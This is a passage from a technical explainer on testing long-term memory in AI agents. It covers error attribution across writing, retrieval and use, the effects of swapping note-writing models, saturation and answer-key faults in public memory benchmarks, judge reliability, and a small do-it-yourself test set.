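The older models were bad at both reading a long history and keeping notes. The newer ones are good at both, and their scores with notes are within a few points, higher or lower, of their scores with the full history. Scores with search improved much less because a better model can't use a passage that the search didn't return. None of these is its maker's strongest model, so the best current models may do better.

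Models get some questions wrong even when they have the whole history. The team put a fact's full history in GPT-6 Luna's prompt and asked how many values the fact had had so far. The model was right 92% of the time when there had been six values, but only 6% of the time when there had been 30. If a user is likely to ask how many times the budget meeting has moved, the agent should keep a running count in the note.

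### Replacing the model that writes the notes

At session 30, the team replaced the model maintaining each store but kept the same model answering questions, then compared the results with those from an otherwise identical run without the switch. Stores built for searching barely changed, but memories that the model rewrites often moved toward what the new model would have produced alone.

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna on an existing notebook raised the share of stored facts that survived by 21 percentage points, and the reverse switch lowered it by 18. Upgrading to a newer model can also lose facts. In the system that keeps the latest session plus a summary, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 lost an extra 64 percentage points of the stored facts, because Haiku 5.5 keeps far less in this kind of summary. Results varied widely between runs, but a loss that large is a good reason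 to copy the store before any upgrade and test the new model on the copy.

### Finding the step that failed

A wrong answer can come from writing (the store never got the fact, or got it garbled), from retrieval (the fact is there but the search missed it) or from use (the model had the fact and ignored it). AgingBench separates these by asking the same questions under three conditions:

1. The system runs as it is, with its own notes and its own search. Call the accuracy a.
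2. A perfect search replaces the system's own. The program gives the model every item in the store that contains the right value or a competing one. Call the accuracy b.
3. The program bypasses the store and gives the model the original messages that contain those values. Call the accuracy c.

Nothing in the second or third condition marks which value is right. The errors then divide into

retrieval = b − a, writing = c − b, use = 1 − c

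Here is an example with invented numbers. Three agents each answer 100 questions, and each gets 60 right.

| Agent (invented) | As it is | Perfect search | Original messages | Retrieval | Writing | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 88 | 96 | 28 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 60 | 64 | 96 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 63 | 68 | 3 | 5 | 32 |

Agent A's notes are mostly fine, so its developer should work on the search, for example by matching names in the question or filtering out superseded notes. Agent B needs better instructions or tools for writing notes, since a better search would raise its score by at most four points. Agent C gets nearly a third of the questions wrong even when it is given the original messages, so it probably needs a stronger model or a clearer prompt.

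One of the team's cases shows how the same wrong answer can come from different steps. The user's budget app, PennyTrack, connects to ZephyrBank, while Alex's tracker connects to StarlingBank. When asked about the user's bank, six of seven systems running on GPT-6 Luna answered "StarlingBank". Three of the six needed a better search and three needed better notes. The search of the raw history had found both banks but missed the line saying that the other app was Alex's, and a perfect search corrected the answer. Mem0 had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank", without identifying the app, and had no note linking ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. Only the original messages corrected its answer. The seventh system, a self-edited notebook, recorded whose app was whose and answered correctly.

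The split is approximate because the model does better when it sees only the relevant messages. At session 50, GPT-6 Luna failed on 2 to 3% of questions with only those messages in the prompt, but on 20% when the program mixed them into what the model had actually received from Mem0. If the stored notes lack dates and the model picks an old one, the method also counts that as a writing fault, which seems right. When the whole memory is in the prompt, there is no search to replace, so the team checks whether the right value appears in the notes. A missing value counts as a writing fault and an overlooked one as a reading fault.

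Tao and colleagues ran a simpler version of the comparison on the 61,210 questions in DyadMem. Given the correct notes, their 16 open-weight models answered an average of 91% of the questions correctly. With notes they had written and retrieved themselves, they answered 48% correctly. The four proprietary models fell from 91% to 57%. Most of the loss therefore occurs before the model starts to answer, much of it when the model selects what to save. The open-weight models captured only 15% of the entries in the human-checked notes.

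The perfect search works only with planted facts, because the tester must know the correct answers in advance. When a real user complains, a developer can find the original message by hand, then check whether the fact is in the store and whether it was in the prompt that produced the answer. This requires logs of the messages, the store and the prompts.

### What the public tests cover

The LongMemEval benchmark, the source of the 78 changed-fact questions used throughout this field, was hard when it appeared. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4o correctly answered 87% of the 500 questions when given only the relevant sessions and 61% when given the full history of about 115,000 tokens.

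The benchmark is now close to saturation. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 95% with Qwen3.8-27B, which developers can run locally. ContextStream's *Context that holds up. Results you can inspect* (2026) reports 96.8%, and Supermemory (2026) reports 100% on the changed facts. ContextStream and Supermemory sell memory products. MemStrata's developers used the benchmark while building their system, though the system also answered 39 of 40 reserved questions correctly. The test can't rank systems when scores are this high, because one changed-fact question is worth 1.3 points.

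Published scores also don't always come from the same test. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) traced one score of 95.6% to a variant that hardly tests memory, because it contains only the relevant sessions, about two per question instead of 40 to 60. On the full version, *LEDGER*'s system scored about 75% in November, and replaying the whole history scored 74%, on a sample that gave seven kinds of question equal weight. Before comparing two scores, a developer should check the variant, the answering model and the judge.

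In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program without a language model to answer questions about MemoryAgentBench's numbered statements. The program follows the benchmark's rule of keeping the newest statement about each fact, then looks up the answer. It got 80% of the 800 questions right, including 94% of the single-step questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75%. A high score on the single-step questions therefore shows little more than that a system can find the newest statement about a fact.

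For 67 questions, following the rule gives an answer that doesn't match the answer key. One list gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto, but the official answer to a question that depends on it is New Delhi. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the key on 10% of these questions, compared with 85% of the questions that the program solved. About a third of the multi-step questions on the longest list have this fault, so a system that follows the rule perfectly could score only about 66% there. Reddy and Challaram reached 41% on those questions with GPT-4o, which looks better against a maximum of 66% than against 100%.

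Memora has the most change. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, simulated ten users for up to a quarter of a year, about 2,000 sessions each. A question about a full quarter comes after an average of 15 relevant updates or deletions, while LongMemEval has at most two. Each question has a list of things the answer must include and a list of outdated things it must leave out. The score is

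max(0, P − λ(1 − F)), where λ = n_out / (n_in + n_out)

P is the share of required items present, F is the share of outdated items absent, and n_in and n_out are the numbers of required and outdated items. If the answer must include "Thursday" and leave out "Tuesday", λ is one half. An answer that includes both days scores 0.5. An answer of "Tuesday" scores 0, the same as "I don't know", so Memora's score doesn't distinguish a confident outdated answer from an admission of not knowing.

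On a month of conversations, MemoryOS and A-Mem scored higher than Nemori when only the required items counted, but Nemori scored higher than both with the penalty. The penalty for memory systems grew as the history got longer, which suggests that outdated notes accumulate faster than the systems retire them. Of 25 failed recommendations checked, 16 came from a preference the user had since dropped.

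Most systems still score under 50 out of 100 on Memora when given three months of conversations. However, all the memory systems it tested used GPT-4o-mini to answer, and a current model would probably do much better.

### Where the scoring misleads

A language model can judge answers however they are worded, and it usually agrees with people on short factual ones. In LEDGER's test, GPT-4o agreed with a human on 59 of 60 verdicts. *EvalMem* (2026), another method for diagnosing memory step by step, found 96.7% agreement on 120 answers with GPT-5 mini. Tao and colleagues found 86.5% agreement on 5,935 answers with the same judge. It wrongly accepted 403 answers and wrongly rejected 397, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the average score even though about one verdict in seven was wrong. A developer who reads only the answers marked as failures will find some correct ones among them and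 miss about as many real errors.

The judge's instructions also affect the score. LongMemEval's judge accepts an answer that includes the old value as long as the updated one is there. This is fair to "Thursday, moved from Tuesday", but the judge may also pass "Tuesday or Thursday", which leaves the current day unclear. MemoryAgentBench's string match would pass it, because it accepts any answer that contains the right words. AgingBench avoids the problem by requiring just the name or number, with at most two extra words. In a check of its scoring, these rules misjudged about 0.3% of answers.

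A model's readiness to guess also affects its score. In DyadMem, Qwen3-4B scored 44% and the larger Qwen3.5-9B scored 38% when each used its own notes, although the larger model was better at saving, updating and retrieving notes. Every question had an answer, but the smaller model declined to answer 16% of the questions and the larger one 43%. The smaller model's notes did not support 27% of its correct answers. Retrieval scores can also be misleading, and Murshed found that they ranked systems in the wrong order.

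Direct questions overstate how well a memory system works. AgingBench turned the same questions into requests, such as drafting an email to the user's current nutritionist, and accuracy fell across the memory systems it tested. Most failed drafts still looked complete, and few included a question to the user about the missing detail. STALE found a similar weakness using everyday requests.

### A small test set to build at home

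A developer can build a useful test with five kinds of case.

| Case | What the agent hears, in separate sessions | Later question or request | A pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | "The budget meeting is on Tuesday." Then: "Let's move it to Thursday." | "Which day is the budget meeting?" | Thursday, with or without the move |
| Unchanged control | "The design review is on Wednesday." | "Which day is the design review?" | Wednesday |
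| Old value presupposed | Same as the changed fact | "Book a room for Tuesday's budget meeting." | The agent points out the move before booking |
| Withdrawn fact | "The supplier call is on Friday." Then: "I misread that, it was never on Friday." | "When is the supplier call?" | The day is unknown |
| Neighbouring fact | "My dentist appointment is on Tuesday", before the budget meeting moves | "Which day is the dentist?" | Tuesday |

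If the agent fails on unchanged control facts as often as on changed ones, the system is losing facts in general and updating isn't the main problem. If it fails only on the changed facts, the fault probably lies in matching or replacing notes. Errors on neighbouring facts suggest that edits are too broad. If the agent answers the direct question correctly but books the room for Tuesday, the outdated day in the user's request, it has the right note but goes along with the user's mistake.

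Some details of the set-up matter:

- Use invented names and values, so that the model can't answer from general knowledge.
- Put unrelated sessions between the statements and the question, and add other people's versions of the same fact, such as the marketing team's budget meeting.
- Ask each question in a new session on a fresh copy of the store, so that one question can't give away the answer to another.
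- Record whether each answer gave the current value, an outdated one or none, because these need different repairs.
- Run the same questions with the full history in the prompt and with no memory at all. The results show roughly how much a perfect store could gain and how much the model can guess.

Twenty cases of each kind will reveal a serious fault but are too few to tell two good systems apart. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 cases and still almost 5 with 100. In AgingBench, testing each memory system on 18 simulated users over 50 sessions, with questions at ten points, cost between $1 and $18 in model fees. That is cheap enough to repeat the test whenever the prompt, the tools or the model that writes the notes changes.
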